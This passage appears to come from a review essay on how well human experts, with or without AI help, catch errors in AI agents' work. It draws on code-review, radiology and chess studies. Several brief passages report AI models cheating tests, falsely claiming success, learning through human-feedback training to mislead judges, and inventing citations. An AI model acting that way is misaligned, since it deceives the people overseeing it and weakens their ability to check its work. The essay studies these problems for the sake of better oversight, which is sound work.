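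Dissanayake and colleagues also found that programmers caught more errors when they had reason to be suspicious. Programmers repaired 28% of the hidden errors in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their solutions had actually performed. They ran extra checks about as often as before but recognised the error more often. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the gain. Suspicion also seems to fade fast. Programmers repaired 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The 1 of 11 result comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence.

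Knowing that an AI wrote the code does less to prompt careful review. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code written by people. When a label falsely attributed part of the code to an AI, reviewers spent longer looking at that part, up to 60% longer for more complex code, but did not scan it more closely. The researchers had planted faults to make the reviews realistic but did not measure who found them.

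*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Singh and colleagues measured whether 385 developers accepted proposed code changes. Labelling a change as AI-written had no detectable effect on whether developers accepted it, but making the code more complex led them to accept more incorrect changes.

Experienced reviewers don't appear to be more suspicious of AI-written code than others. A survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that people were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if an AI had written it, even when it had passed automatic tests. This extra reluctance was almost unrelated to their code review experience (a correlation of 0.05). The finding concerns how readily reviewers object to a change, not how well they can tell whether it contains errors.

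### Knowing the particular piece of work

A reviewer may know a programming language well but not know the program under review. Developers believe this matters, though the evidence here consists of their opinions rather than counts of errors found. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier research in which developers linked the quality of a review to the reviewer's expertise and familiarity with the code. In their own survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said it is hard to validate plausible AI-written code without reliable knowledge of the project.

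*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) covers research showing that defects are hard to find when the evidence for them is scattered across a program. Reviewers with a larger working memory, which holds the information a person is using, found more of these defects. Someone who already knows the program may recognise whole parts of it as single units and so have less to hold in mind. If so, familiarity should help most with scattered errors. Testing this would require comparing reviewers who know a program with equally skilled reviewers who don't.

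An agent's work is at first unfamiliar even to the person who asked for it. One of the two data scientists who recognised the label leakage told Ma and colleagues that it is difficult to go back into an analysis built by an AI, and much easier to return to one's own. Experts who do a task themselves learn how its parts fit together, so delegating it can remove some of their advantage.

### Types of error and who catches them

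The table below sorts errors by what a reviewer must know or do to find them. The figures come from small experiments on different tasks, so they show only roughly which errors people tend to catch and are not general catch rates. General experience seems to matter least for errors that depend on a specialised field's conventions. AI reviewers' catch rates for such errors also varied in *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), from 0% to 100% depending on how obscure the convention was.

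| Type of error | Example | Knowledge needed to see it | Who catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface slip | A program returns nothing and fails its check | Very little, since the failure is visible | Experts and novices alike, as Dissanayake and colleagues found |
| Requirement broken in unusual cases | A timetable merges back-to-back classes | What the task requires, and which input would test it | Between 8% and 75% of programmers, with advanced ones ahead of beginners |
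| Poor choice stated openly | A plan to measure adoption leaves out non-users | What question the work should answer | Often more than half of reviewers, from several professions |
| Internal contradiction | The text describes data preparation that the code does not do | How to read both parts, and a habit of comparing them | None of 20 reviewers, including eight experts, in the experiment by Ma and colleagues |
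| Claim unsupported by the data | The commentary passes over correlations of almost zero | What the number means, and a habit of going back to it | None of 20 reviewers; three noticed a misleading chart axis |
| Broken domain convention | A program takes a user's identity from the request | The specific convention, which general experience may not provide | One of the 14 developers whom Bappy and colleagues watched |
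| Missing safeguard | A web application has no protection against forged requests | That the safeguard should be there | Very few developers; about 95% of the programs that Jost and colleagues tested lacked it |
| Invalid method | A model predicts a label made from its own features | How the method can fail, and how the agent built this case | Two expert data scientists; no novices, and most experts missed it too |

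## Whether methods for finding human mistakes work on agents' mistakes

Experts learn where people tend to go wrong, and they check those places first. This works well for colleagues and students, whose mistakes resemble ones the expert has seen or made before. It may work less well on an agent's output if agents go wrong in other places.

A formula shows how much this could matter. Sort the errors in a body of work into types. A reviewer's overall catch rate is the sum, over all types, of each type's share of the errors (s) multiplied by the reviewer's catch rate for that type (c):

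overall catch rate = s₁c₁ + s₂c₂ + … + sₙcₙ

Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of errors of familiar types and 20% of errors of unfamiliar types. Suppose also that familiar types make up 90% of the errors in a colleague's work but only half of those in an agent's.

Colleague: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Agent: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50

The reviewer catches 74% of the colleague's errors but only 50% of the agent's, despite being equally skilled and careful with both. If the colleague made 100 errors and the agent made only 50, the reviewer would still miss about as many of the agent's (25) as of the colleague's (26).

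The drop of 24 percentage points is the change in the mix (40 points) multiplied by the gap between the two catch rates (60 points). Evidence that agents make different errors is therefore not enough to conclude that reviewers will catch a smaller share of them. The errors that agents make more often must also be ones that reviewers catch less often.

### How the mix of errors differs

The largest comparison of human and AI errors concerns computer code. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) uses 507,044 short pieces of Python and Java that people wrote for public projects, each with a description of what it should do. Three language models, the kind of AI system that agents run on, wrote code from the same descriptions. Automatic tools then searched all the code for defects and security weaknesses.

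The proportions differed a great deal. Command injection, which lets an attacker run commands on someone else's computer, made up 9% of the security weaknesses in people's Python code and between 21% and 34% of those in the models' code. Failing to check for unusual conditions made up 51% of the weaknesses in people's code but only 4% in ChatGPT's. (These shares are calculated from the published counts.) People and models each produced between 43 and 45 kinds of weakness, so the models did not seem to be adding new kinds. But a reviewer who had learned from human code to look mainly for unchecked conditions would have focused on a weakness that was rare in ChatGPT's code.

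The comparison has serious limits. The tools detect suspicious patterns in code but cannot check whether a program computes the right result. The models were not agents, and they are now old, with ChatGPT's code dating from April 2023. Some of the difference may also come from the set-up. The models' most common defect in Python was accepting an input and never using it. ChatGPT, which received only the description, did this about 33,000 times. The other two models did it about 112,000 and 213,000 times, but they also received the first line of the human version, which fixed the list of inputs. They may therefore have had to accept inputs that made sense only inside the original project.

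*PROBE* (2026) sorted bugs into 33 types and compared those that coding agents found in software with those its maintainers had fixed. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 18.5% of the agents' findings but 9.9% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers concentrated more on incomplete handling of inputs and errors in the parts of a program that other software uses. Most of the agents' additional findings were real bugs. Maintainers may have known about some of them but had more urgent things to fix, so the comparison shows what people prioritise and not necessarily what they can find.

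Other evidence suggests that unfamiliar errors may be easier to catch than familiar ones. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 126 studies and fit nearly all the bugs into categories that engineers had devised for human code. This is partly because the survey sorted bugs by technical form, not by cause. A call to a function that a model invented would go in the same category as a call to a function whose name a programmer misremembered.

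But Gao and colleagues also describe a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers who use language models for code. Respondents considered most bug patterns easy to identify. The hard ones were misunderstandings of the request, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten special cases, which most resemble the bugs developers make themselves. If that is right, reviewers would catch a larger share of errors as errors became less familiar. Respondents could report only the bugs they had noticed, though, so a type of error they consistently missed would not have appeared in their answers.

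### Invented citations

An experiment with scientists gives a clearer example of an error that experts overlook because people rarely make it. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists and engineers with 10 to 45 years of research experience at a NASA research centre. Each chose three papers they had written and asked an AI system 12 questions about them. As they first read the answers, they said what they thought aloud and noted whatever seemed wrong. They then assessed the answers again with a checklist of error types.

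On the first reading, all ten experts noticed places where the system had misinterpreted a paper, and eight noticed that it had missed a main point. Only one noticed invented citation details, such as false author names or journal titles, because the system had got that expert's own name wrong. With the checklist, eight experts found such details by the paper's count, although its text names only five.

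These people were judging answers about their own papers, so they knew the material. A scientist who reads a colleague's summary checks whether the colleague understood the work, and rarely has reason to suspect that a reference is made up. In earlier tests, the same system had cited page 13 of a ten-page article and table 19 of a paper with four tables. Anyone could catch such errors by checking the citations, but few people would think to do so.

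The experiment does not prove that unfamiliarity was the cause. References are tedious to check no matter who wrote them, and the experts' questions were about the content of their papers. Martin-Boyle and colleagues also had no human-written answers for comparison, and their system ran on Mixtral, a small and now old model. The checklist revealed no further invented numbers or technical terms, perhaps because the answers contained few.

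### Scattered errors and misleading polish

Reviewers rarely check everything, so they rely on expectations about where errors occur. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that people's mistakes cluster at the edges of their knowledge, that people make more of them when tired, and that they often admit when they don't know something. They think language models' errors are scattered more evenly across topics, and that the models state them as confidently as correct claims.

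If an agent's errors are independent of one another, spot checks lose much of their value. Suppose a report contains 20 calculations and a reviewer checks four at random. Nine out of ten human writers understand the method and get every calculation right, while the tenth misunderstands it and gets half of them wrong. An agent has a 5% chance of getting each calculation wrong, independently of the others. Both average one error per report. If the four checked calculations are correct, the expected number of remaining errors falls to about 0.05 for the human writer, because one who misunderstood the method would almost certainly have got at least one of the four wrong. For the agent it falls only to 0.8, because the results for those four don't help predict the other 16.

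Real agents' errors are probably not that scattered. A mathematician in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* found chatbots' arguments mostly correct on standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier of the field, where a person would also struggle. Schneier and Sanders themselves note some human-like weaknesses, such as remembering the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Their essay includes no measurements of how much errors cluster.

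Polished writing can also mislead reviewers. In The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*, the mathematician Terence Tao describes flawed AI proofs that look perfect. He says the errors are subtle but turn out to be "really stupid" once found, and that no human would have made them. When a person writes a proof, careful presentation is decent evidence of careful thought because both take effort, but a language model can produce fluent text easily.

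Another mathematician, Emily Riehl, explained in the Lean Zulip chat's *AI-written mathematical proofs* (2025) why readers can trust human proofs more than the text alone would justify. The author can often supply a missing step, and the theorem is often true even when the written proof contains a mistake. Reviewers have less reason to extend the same tolerance to a machine's proof. According to OpenAI's *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (2026), Tao's remedy is to have software such as Lean check proofs. Such a check does not depend on what kind of mistake the reviewer expects, but it works only for claims that someone can state formally.

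### Training on human approval

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute make the most developed argument that agents' errors will be harder to spot. They discuss alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. One plan is for agents to do more and more of this research, including judging whether the next generation of agents is safe. They argue that this plan could produce convincing but wrong safety assessments even if no agent deliberately sabotages the work.

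Agents will probably make some mistakes that people would not on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on one model implies about another. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. A reviewer would probably examine the design and the statistics before thinking about file names. Agents may also come to rely on arguments that people cannot follow, and copies of the same model may repeat the same flaw across many papers.

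In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Training does nothing to remove errors that the raters can't recognise, so the errors that remain are the ones people tend to miss.

In the earlier example of 100 errors, 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar, suppose that each round of training removes exactly the errors that human raters catch. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the raters then examines the remaining errors.

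| | Familiar errors | Unfamiliar errors | Reviewer's catch rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 74% | 26 |
| After one round | 18 | 8 | 62% | 10 |
| After two rounds | 3.6 | 6.4 | 42% | 5.8 |

The catch rate falls, but the reviewer also misses fewer errors. Selection of this kind leaves errors that are harder to find, but it doesn't make the work less reliable. The number of missed errors would rise only if something else also happened, such as training that taught the model to make wrong answers more convincing, or people giving agents harder tasks because the easy ones went well.

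There is some evidence that training can make wrong answers more convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge a model's answers to questions about a text and to programming problems, usually within three to ten minutes. Training on human feedback made the model better at persuading people that it was right but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the questions and 18.3% for the programs. The researchers used a standard training method and were not trying to produce a misleading model. People with more time might have caught more errors, and the tasks were far simpler than research.

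Bowkis and colleagues offer less evidence for their other claims. They point to convincing but false proofs and to agents that oversell unfinished work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. These figures show that models produce misleading work, especially when tasks are hard, but not that reviewers catch such work less often than they catch human errors. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of these errors are currently fairly easy to catch, and their argument is mainly a forecast about harder tasks. To test it, researchers would need to give the same reviewers human and agent work on the same task and compare how often they catch the errors in each.

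### Errors that a teacher would recognise

Some AI errors closely resemble human ones. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test of whether AI models can find errors in scientific papers. For the paper, experts in mathematics and materials science examined the complaints that OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had made about two withdrawn manuscripts.

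The materials science paper recommended an acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre but described using acid at 0.2 moles per litre. The o3 model reported this as a contradiction, but the first figure was the concentration in the final mixture and the second was the concentration of the acid before it was added. A student who had not worked through the dilution could easily make the same mistake. On the mathematics paper, Gemini reasoned sensibly from a false statement, as a student might after misremembering a fact. It also misread the materials science paper, attributing a result about one compound to another.

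An expert who has taught the subject would know these errors well, and years of marking students' work might help them review an agent's. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the models date from 2025 and were checking research rather than doing it. The resemblance also rests on the experts' judgement. They judged that o3 had simply made up another complaint, about the use of a theorem in the mathematics paper.

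Records from real software projects also give little sign that existing checks miss agents' errors unusually often. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) traced bugs to the code changes that introduced them and found that agents' changes carried no higher risk than people's. The share of agents' changes that introduced bugs fell over time, although only one of the quarterly declines was statistically significant, and it was small.

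This method can count only bugs that somebody eventually found, so it would miss the errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues most. People may also have given agents easier work. Even if the number of bugs is similar, the kinds of bugs may differ. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined agents' repairs that projects had already accepted and found that most of the remaining problems made the code harder to maintain. Bugs were rarer, but the analysis tool often put them in its most serious category.

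### Whether reviewers can learn agents' habits

Even if agents' errors are unfamiliar now, reviewers might get used to them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for trusting a person's intuition. The first is a regular environment, where the available cues have a stable relationship to what happens. Kahneman and Klein consider medicine and firefighting fairly regular, but the future price of an individual share close to unpredictable. The second is enough opportunity to learn the regularities, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

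Reviewers of an agent's work can draw on their knowledge of the task and of the model's habits. An expert's knowledge of what correct work looks like stays valid when the model changes, because a refund must reduce a customer's balance whichever model wrote the billing program. But developers replace their models every few months, and the next model may not share the last one's tendency to invent references or to forget a certain kind of special case. A reviewer who stops checking the places where the old model was reliable could miss the new model's errors.

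Some mistakes do seem to be common across models. The mathematician in Scientific American reported that every model consulted had made the same mistake of assuming that a rule for ordinary categories, a type of abstract structure, also holds for certain infinite-dimensional ones. All three models that Cotroneo and colleagues tested produced far more command injection vulnerabilities than people did. Reviewers have more time and more reason to learn shared patterns like these than mistakes specific to one model.

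Feedback is the harder condition to meet. A reviewer who catches an error learns from it, but one who accepts wrong work usually hears nothing and may take the silence as confirmation. Suppose someone reviews ten pieces of work a day, and 2% of them contain a particular unfamiliar error. Over 60 working days, roughly the lifetime of a model, the reviewer sees 12 examples and, at a catch rate of 20%, notices two or three, which is very little to learn from. Programmers get more feedback than most reviewers, because tests and crashes reveal some of the errors they missed. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in alignment research, the first clear feedback on a mistaken safety assessment could be a dangerous system already in use.

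How people and AI divide the work of reviewing also affects what people can learn. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), people working alone did 8% of the recorded reviews of agents' code changes, compared with 25% for human-written changes in the same projects. Reviews that combined people and AI were more common for agents' changes (34% against 22%). When an AI reviewer points out an error that a person missed, that person gets feedback they would otherwise lack, but people who leave the search to the AI get little practice at finding errors.

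People can also learn patterns of error that don't resemble human error. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams. For some participants the tool failed on the simplest diagrams, and for others on the most complex. Participants then bid money for the chance to use it. More errors led to lower bids, but failing on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than failing on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can adapt to strange patterns of failure if the patterns are clear enough, as they have with calculators, which are very good at arithmetic but can't do other tasks. The experiment measured willingness to use the tool, not the ability to catch its errors, and the pattern was much simpler than any in a real agent's work.

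Reviewers may not need to discover the patterns in an agent's errors themselves. NASA's scientists found invented citations using a checklist of error types drawn from other experts' reviews of the same system. Such a list can save a reviewer months of learning, as long as someone updates it when the model changes.

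## How expectations make experts miss errors

The bookkeeper in the grocery example found the missing month because an expected figure drew attention to the right column. Expectations also draw attention away from everything else, so a reviewer can miss an error that would be obvious to anyone who looked for it. Psychologists have studied several ways this happens, mostly with medical images and chess problems. In most comparisons, experts do about as well as novices or somewhat better. A few experiments found that experts do worse, and popular accounts often present this as the general rule.

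### Inattentional blindness

In the best-known demonstration of inattentional blindness, people were so busy counting basketball passes in a video that about half missed a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene.

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) adapted the idea for 24 radiologists, who scrolled through five sets of lung scans looking for nodules, small abnormal growths. The last set contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and more than half of those had looked directly at it, as Hults, Ding and colleagues recount in *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (2024). But all 25 people without medical training missed the gorilla too, and they were worse at finding nodules. Hults and colleagues think too few radiologists saw the gorilla, only four, to show whether expertise made a difference.

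Another experiment is more relevant to reviewing than the gorilla study because the missed abnormalities could harm a patient. Fifty radiologists searched chest scans for nodules, and the last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three did not report the mass, and 15 did not report the lymph nodes. Years of experience did not predict who missed them. The mass may have been harder to notice than the lymph nodes because it lay outside the chest wall and the radiologists were looking for nodules inside it. Similarly, a reviewer checking an agent's statistics might not notice that the data come from the wrong country.

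People find much more when they know what to look for. In one comparison, specialists doing a routine reading of brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions found lesions in 39 of them. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found them in 55.5 patients on average. Braz and colleagues' security prompt probably helped code reviewers for a similar reason.

People who say they noticed nothing unusual may still have seen something, so "blindness" may be too strong a word. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with about 25,000 people. In one, a red line appeared for a fifth of a second while participants were judging the arms of a cross. Among those who said they had noticed nothing unusual, 64% could still say which side the line had been on, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In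 the last experiment, 71% of people who saw an extra object reported noticing something, as did 7% of people who saw none. These rates give a signal-detection criterion (c) of 0.45, which means participants set a fairly high threshold for reporting anything. Some reviewers who say they saw nothing odd may likewise have a weak impression that a more specific question would bring out, although judging a flashed line is very different from reading a report.

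### A familiar solution can hide a better one

The Einstellung effect occurs when a familiar solution comes to mind and keeps people from finding a better one. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins taught people a method for measuring out water with jugs. He then gave them a problem that looked similar but needed a simpler method, and 64% failed. In a later control group that had not practised the first method, only 5% failed.

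*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) tested whether the effect also occurs in experts. Chess players were asked to find the fastest win in a position with two solutions. One was smothered mate, a five-move sequence that every good player knows, and the other was a less familiar three-move win. Players who missed the shorter win then saw almost the same position, with one piece moved so that smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second version.

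| Players | Skill above average (standard deviations) | Found the shorter win beside smothered mate | Found it without smothered mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 5.5 | 100% | Not needed |
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

The familiar solution lowered masters' performance to roughly that of Class B players, who are three standard deviations weaker. Players who missed the shorter win looked for it about as long as those who found it, typically for seven to ten seconds, so lack of effort does not explain the drop. Experts also underestimate the effect. Twelve other strong players, after seeing both solutions, predicted on average that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter one, but none of the 11 candidate masters did.

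Bilalić and colleagues then recorded the eye movements of another group of candidate masters. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* explains that after finding smothered mate, the players said they were looking for something faster, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in smothered mate. They believed they were searching with an open mind. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* reports that one player, on learning what they had missed, insisted that it must have been a different position: "I would have noticed such a simple solution".

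None of this makes experts worse than novices. The strongest players did not show the effect, and when Bilalić and colleagues showed the original position to some players below candidate master, all of them missed the shorter win. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, compared 17 experts with 17 novices, who were unrated club players. In one position the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder, which every expert and most novices avoided.

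For reviewers, the effect is probably strongest when an agent's work is adequate. A programmer who would have solved a problem the same way as the agent may miss a much simpler design, but is more likely to notice if the usual method gives the wrong result. The effect may also make errors harder to diagnose. If the bookkeeper had attributed the jump in profit to higher prices, they might have checked the price list and overlooked the missing invoices.

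### Satisfaction of search

A reviewer who has found one error may be more likely to miss the next. *How did I miss that?* describes a radiologist who finds one fracture and is then less likely to find a second in the same image. Radiology researchers have studied this problem for over 50 years under the name satisfaction of search (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021, *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*). It differs from inattentional blindness because people miss something they are looking for.

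The name "satisfaction of search" comes from an early theory that searchers stop after their first find because they are satisfied with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* explains that later tests contradicted this theory, and many psychologists now prefer the neutral term "subsequent search misses". But the theory may have been partly right. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) had people look for faint faces in detailed photographs of natural scenes, some containing an easy face, some a hard one and some both. They report evidence that searchers did stop too early.

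The remedy depends on the cause. If reviewers stop early, requiring them to read to the end could help. If they keep reading but the first error still occupies their attention, it would probably work better to have them reread the work later or have someone else read it. Agents may make the problem worse by correcting errors so quickly, because a reviewer who asks for a correction straight away may check only the corrected passage and never return to the rest.

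*Great expectations* reports that professionals and non-professionals both miss second targets, so expertise does not fully prevent these misses. In that experiment, searchers found both targets in about 55% of the displays that had two. This figure alone does not measure the effect, because the second target might have been hard to find anyway. To measure the effect in documents, researchers would need to plant the same error alone in some copies and beside a more obvious error in others. Ma and colleagues planted several errors in each document, so satisfaction of search could explain some of what their participants missed, but the design cannot show how much.

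### Reading what should be there

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even though they know the story is about Noah. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. It is an example of knowledge neglect, the failure to use knowledge one has.

Erickson and Mattson, who discovered the illusion in 1981, warned participants that some questions might be faulty. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* reports that participants still gave the expected answer to 52% of the faulty questions, even though they knew the facts. The figure fell to 26.5% when participants judged whether a statement beginning with the wrong name was true or false.

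According to *The Moses illusion*, the best-supported explanation is that readers first check roughly whether the words fit together and look closely only if something seems off. Moses fits well enough because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure who received commands from God about water. Nixon does not fit, and the illusion disappears when his name replaces Moses's. An agent's report might similarly give gross profit where the sentence needs net profit. Because both terms belong to the same subject, a reader who knows the difference could still miss the mistake.

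In *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested whether people still miss false premises in their own field. Experts missed fewer of them there, but still missed some. *Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people's later memory suffered when they failed to notice such errors, so a reviewer who overlooks a false statement may later remember it as true.

An experiment with written medical reports comes closer to proofreading. Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021), in *Don't blink*, gave 90 physicians four scan reports, with three minutes to read each one and note any abnormalities. In one report, the researchers had inserted an irrelevant sentence between two findings about bones. Of the physicians whose report contained a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, 75% noticed it, compared with only 22% of those whose report contained a normal result from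 an eye examination.

The eye result was out of place, but it sounded like it belonged in a medical report. Some physicians may have noticed it but not written it down, because the form asked for abnormalities and the result was normal. Senior physicians noticed the inserted sentences more often than physicians in training did (61% versus 43%), but the difference could be due to chance.

### When errors become rare

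Reviewers also form expectations about how often errors occur. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search images for a target. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did (reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). Radiologists, airport security officers and drivers watching for hazards all show this low-prevalence effect (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Experts are therefore susceptible to it, but this does not show that they are more susceptible than novices.

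Inattention may explain much of the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues studied 60 members of the public searching for common or rare targets, and the title of their 2026 paper states their conclusion: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. But people may also have good reason to object less often when errors are rare. In signal detection theory, a reviewer should object when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from wrong work as from correct work:

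β = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here p is the share of work that contains errors. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β is 1 when half the work is wrong and 99 when 1% is. At 1%, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who followed this rule would catch only about 10% of the errors and raise almost no false alarms. Keeping the neutral threshold of β = 1, which catches 84%, would make sense only if a miss were about 99 times as bad as a false alarm. That may well be true in some safety work, so a reviewer there should not let the threshold rise as errors become rare.

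The next table applies the miss rates from Wolfe and colleagues to 1,000 pieces of an agent's work, before and after the agent improves.

| Share of work with an error | Errors | Miss rate | Errors missed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 | 465 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |

The reviewer's miss rate more than quadruples, but far fewer errors get through. Once the agent makes fewer than 35 errors per 1,000 pieces, fewer get through than before even if the reviewer catches none of them. However, the reviewer now examines about 143 pieces for every error caught, up from about two.

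Total harm could still rise if people give the better agent riskier work, or if they overestimate the protection that review provides. A company that measured a 93% catch rate when errors were common would be wrong to expect the same rate when errors are rare. Experiments with planted errors may also overestimate catch rates, because they usually make errors more common than they are in everyday work with a good agent.

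Applying these results to documents and code requires several assumptions. People doing a visual search generally know what the target looks like, but an agent's errors can take many forms. It is also unclear whether to measure rarity per claim or per report. If each of 200 claims in a report has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 87% of such reports contain at least one error. A reviewer might therefore expect to find something wrong in most reports yet still trust each sentence. Reviewers can also use automatic tests, which work equally well however rare errors are, provided that someone still writes suitable tests and reads the results.

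There is some evidence that the effect extends to text. *Memory and the Moses illusion* reports that people caught a larger share of the false premises in written questions when false premises were more common. Dissanayake and colleagues also found that programmers repaired fewer errors after a correct task than after a failed one, though that result came from very few people. Reviewers therefore seem likely to catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve, but the 7% and 30% figures are not estimates for code review.

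The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in later work, and only one helped people find rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy was short bursts of searching in which targets were common and people were told whether they had been right. It also raised false alarms, so it may only have made people more willing to report a target. A company could try something similar by occasionally planting known errors in an agent's work and telling reviewers which ones they missed.

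### Are experts blinder than novices?

The idea that expertise makes people rigid is older than the gorilla experiments, and some of the evidence for it has not held up. In one well-known study, waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water in a tilted glass, but Bilalić and colleagues note that a better-controlled replication found the opposite. In another, expert bridge players had more trouble than novices adapting to deep rule changes, but still played the changed game better. In a third, people who knew more about baseball did worse on word puzzles when their knowledge suggested wrong answers. Bilalić and colleagues object that this tested skill at word puzzles, not at baseball.

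*Does Expertise Reduce Rates of Inattentional Blindness?* (Ekelund, Fernsund and colleagues, 2022) provides the most direct evidence on inattentional blindness. It combined 14 comparisons involving 1,153 people and found that 56% of experts and 62% of novices missed the unexpected object or event. The experts' odds of noticing were 1.33 times the novices', but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.78 to 2.28, so the data are compatible with experts being modestly worse at noticing or considerably better. Experts noticed more often than novices in ten of the 14 comparisons. The table shows six of them, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

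| People and task | Unexpected object or event | Experts who noticed | Novices who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police officers and trainees at a simulated traffic stop | A pistol on the dashboard | 67% | 42% |
| Basketball players and students counting passes | A person in a gorilla suit | 63% | 33% |
| Advanced and basic life-support providers watching a resuscitation | A disconnected oxygen supply | 30% | 20% |
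| Soldiers who monitor security cameras and members of the public watching a staged crime | A woman leaving a suspicious parcel | 40% | 50% |
| Anaesthetists and medical students watching a simulated operation | The patient's head moving, or a leaking catheter | 32% | 61% |
| More and less experienced nurses treating a simulated patient | Signs of the patient's condition | 48% | 84% |

The last two results are the most worrying, because the experts missed things that matter in their work. Ekelund and colleagues found no notable sign that experts did better when the unexpected thing was relevant to their field. But most of the samples were small, and Hults and colleagues argue that many medical studies did not strictly measure inattentional blindness. The anaesthetists, for instance, were supposed to be looking for abnormalities. A survey of 699 anaesthetists and trainees, which Ekelund and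 colleagues did not include, found little difference by experience, and only 4.9% of respondents reported a gorilla's head in a chest X-ray.

A later experiment gives better evidence that expertise itself can cause blindness. In *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, Robson and Tangen (2023) asked 40 fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to judge whether pairs of prints matched. The last pair contained a gorilla. For half of each group, it was small and near the edge of a print. Six of 20 analysts and four of 20 novices noticed it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For the other half, a large gorilla formed by thicker ridges covered most of the print. Nine of 20 novices noticed it, but only two of 20 analysts did, even though the analysts spent about twice as long on the pair.

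Analysts learn to disregard thick ridges because ridges print thicker when a finger presses harder. Ignoring them probably helps with the real task, at which the analysts were right 93% of the time and the novices 69%. The difference in how often the two groups noticed the gorilla is not very certain, because it was no longer statistically significant when Robson and Tangen counted only people who mentioned the gorilla before any follow-up questions. Age may also have contributed, since the analysts were on average about twice as old as the novices and inattentional blindness can increase with age. However, age alone would not explain why the groups differed only on the large gorilla.

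If the explanation is right, experts are most likely to do worse than novices at catching errors in the things their experience has taught them to ignore. An experienced programmer may have learned to skip long configuration files because people rarely change them by hand. But an agent can change such a file as easily as any other, and a novice who reads everything might notice an error there that the programmer misses.

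## Whether expertise protects against an AI's wrong suggestion

Reviewers often see a machine's answer before forming their own. Software may circle a spot on a scan before the radiologist opens it, and an agent's report usually states its conclusion before the evidence. Experts are better than novices at recognising evidence that an answer is wrong, so expertise seems likely to protect them from automation bias.

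But protection has to mean rejecting wrong suggestions while still accepting correct ones, so an experiment has to measure both.

### How a suggestion shifts judgement

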